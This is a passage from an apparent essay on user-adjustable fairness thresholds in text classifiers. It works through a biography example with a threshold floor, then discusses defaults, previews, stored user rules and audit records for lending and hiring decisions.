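Even if users are only allowed to tighten the threshold, they can still hurt someone. A stricter threshold may remove useful information and so produce more mistakes about the affected person. As Luo and colleagues point out, improving fairness for one attribute can worsen it for another, and improving it on one metric can worsen it on another. If a loan officer tightened the threshold for gender and so widened the gap between age groups, older applicants would have reason to complain.

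Users can therefore reasonably raise or lower the threshold when the result mostly affects them, as with Bleep. In lending and hiring, a bank or employer should set one threshold for everybody before it sees the applications. An officer who thinks it is too loose or too strict can argue for changing it.

### A floor and a personal setting on one biography

The nurse's biography from the earlier examples shows how the two levels work together. Suppose someone is browsing biographies out of interest, and no job depends on the result. The classifier gives "her" a gender score of 0.90, "midwifery" 0.65, "patients" 0.40 and "clinic" 0.10, and it reduces the influence of any word that scores above the threshold. The default threshold is 0.50 and F is 0.80.

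| Reader's setting | Threshold applied | Words with reduced influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | her, midwifery |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | her |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | her |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | her, midwifery, patients |

If the reader sets the threshold to 0.70, "midwifery" regains its full influence. At 0.95, "her" would too if there were no floor, but the system applies 0.80 instead. At 0.30, only "clinic" keeps its full influence, and the classifier might well label the nurse a doctor or a receptionist, so the strictest setting could give the least accurate description of her.

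The system has to compare the floor with scores that the reader can't edit. In the earlier InterFair example, a comment that pronouns are fine lowered the score of "her" from 0.90 to 0.45, which is below every threshold in this table except 0.30. A safer version would keep the original scores and require the edited score to be within the reader's setting and the original score to be within the floor. A comment defending "midwifery" would then succeed, because the word's original score of 0.65 is below the floor of 0.80, while the comment about pronouns would fail.

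A floor can also be wrong. If "midwifery" had an original score of 0.85, no reader could restore the word, even though it describes a qualification. Someone would need the power to approve an exception, preferably for every biography that contains the word. This is one use for the appeals that Wong wants.

A limit on words also doesn't guarantee fair results for groups. A recruiting site could apply the floor to every biography and still overlook more female surgeons than male ones, so it would need a separate limit on that gap. Even then, Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties may have little to do with what happens to people. The site could find men and women equally well while recruiters contacted mostly the men.

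### Defaults and previews

The default matters a great deal because many people will probably never change it. For settings that mainly affect the user, one reasonable approach is to choose the default whose mistakes are easiest to correct. A reader can open a comment that an overly strict language filter has hidden, but if the filter is too loose, she has already read the abuse. A strict default therefore makes sense for a personal filter, as long as it shows where it has hidden something. This reasoning doesn't extend to removing comments for everyone, because then the writer loses the audience too.

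Users also need separate controls for which attributes matter and how much. Someone who wants religion to have no influence but doesn't mind age having a little can't express this with one fairness slider. Where users can choose the strength, a description of its effects, such as "About three of your next ten recommendations will change," would be easier to judge than a number such as 0.4.

A preview can show these effects before the user commits to a setting. It should include cases other than the one on the screen, because a change that improves one recommendation may make others worse. But Taka and colleagues showed people live fairness figures and found that better information doesn't guarantee fairer results.

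In hiring, the employer should preview settings on old or invented applications, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to suit a favourite candidate.

### Remembering choices

Because InterFair does not retain corrections, a user may have to make almost the same one for every biography. Kirk and colleagues regard this kind of effort as a risk in itself, since users do unpaid work that benefits the company. They are especially concerned about minorities, who may have to correct a system more often because its developers did not have them in mind.

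A system can save people this work by storing their choices, but it should avoid inferring their personalities. Kirk and colleagues describe a project in which a language model inferred people's values from single remarks. It took "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and a parent's talk of forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as a sign that the parent valued power and conformity. Diaconescu and colleagues more carefully call their inferred sensitivity profiles a proxy, but a chatbot that acted on such a profile could still misjudge its user.

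It would be safer to store the rule the user stated, such as "ignore names when you guess a profession". She could read, edit or delete it, and the system could keep it on her own device. Even a short list of rules can be revealing, since a person who asks a system to ignore religion may have had trouble because of hers. The system should not use the rules for anything else, such as advertising.

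If hundreds of users make the same correction, the developer should consider making it the default. That would apply their private choices to everyone, so the change needs the same scrutiny as any other default. The most active users may not be typical, and a group of prejudiced users could coordinate their feedback.

### Records for the affected person

A rejected applicant can't challenge a threshold she doesn't know about. If a lender or employer uses adjustable software, it should record which attributes the software protected, which threshold applied, and who last changed it and when. It should also record what the decision would have been at the default threshold. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan at the default has specific grounds for appeal, and an auditor can check whether women are refused loans in this way more often than men.

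The record should include settings that the officer tried and abandoned. If she tested six thresholds and kept the only one that rejected a particular applicant, a record of the final setting alone would look ordinary. The record doesn't need to reveal her private opinions or other applicants' files.
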